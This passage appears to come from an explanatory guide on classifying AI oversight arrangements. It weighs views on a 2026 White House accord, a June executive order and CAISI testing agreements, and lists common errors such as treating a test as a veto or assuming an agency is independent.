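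The Center for American Progress and Sanders both treat the penalty for refusing as decisive, but they disagree about how large it is. Sanders found no penalty in the order's text, while the center found a large one in what officials did that summer. A White House official read the law as Sanders did, but did not object to it, when he told CNBC that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. The threat of a penalty is probably real for a developer that sells to the government and has already quarreled with it, and weaker for others. But even a strong threat does not amount to oversight if officials can use it for reasons unrelated to safety.

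The last group worries most about who writes the standard. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argued that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). David Sacks also worries that companies will write their own rules, but he expects this when the government does too much, whereas Wheeler expects it when the government does too little. Sacks called Dario Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture", and he had praised the June order because it "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime.

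OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In June its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions" with "broad stakeholder input". Within about two months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had edited a draft framework that the public has still not seen. This process was very different from the one Lehane had described, though OpenAI could fairly reply that the White House decided who saw the draft.

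Judging an arrangement only by who wrote its standard also gives odd results. The June order scores 2 for the standard and the EU code only 1, so the order would count as more public, even though no agency can use it to stop a release. Boeing's engineers also worked to a public standard. Wheeler's criticism is most convincing for the accord because the companies also control nearly everything else there.

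### Common errors in classifying

Most mistakes come from answering one question and assuming that the other answers follow.

- Taking the word "oversight" as an answer. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the accord that people need to provide "oversight and transparency, and that's what these leaders are going to do", according to Scribner and colleagues. He apparently meant the executives who had just signed it. The mistake is easy to spot once the overseers have names, because they work for the companies.
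- Assuming that a government agency is independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) called CAISSI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" while reporting that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. "Independent" is a warning sign when nobody adds from whom.
- Treating a test as a veto. An account with this error describes the tests in detail and stops at the findings, without explaining who could act on a bad result.
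- Crediting one arrangement with the powers of another. The Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5, so the case does not show that CAISI's agreements can stop a release. Similarly, the Commission's power to fine developers comes from the AI Act, not from the code. The document under discussion will not contain the power in question.
- Counting penalties that apply to someone else. In the June order, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. After the accord, he said that the authorities would "nab" those who misuse models, as Duball reported. In both cases the likely defendant is a user, and the developer's obligations stay the same.
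- Overlooking the government's part. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) stated that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors they select. That describes the accord well, but it leaves out years of tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Words such as "entirely" are worth checking against a list of published government tests.
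- Classifying a plan as if it were already in use. When the White House completed its framework in August, it did not disclose when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A claim that the framework works should come with the name of a model that has gone through it.
- Leaving out the date. The CAISI agreements would have scored 0 for refusal in May 2026 and score 1 now, though nobody announced a change to their terms. Two careful writers who disagree about the agreements may simply be describing different months.
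- Using the label as a verdict. Trump meant "self-policing" as praise, and the computer scientist Robin Jia used the same word as a criticism. Londoño thought the accord "in many ways a positive step" and still connected it with self-regulation. Someone who makes this mistake will change the label after changing their mind about the companies, even if all six answers are the same as before.
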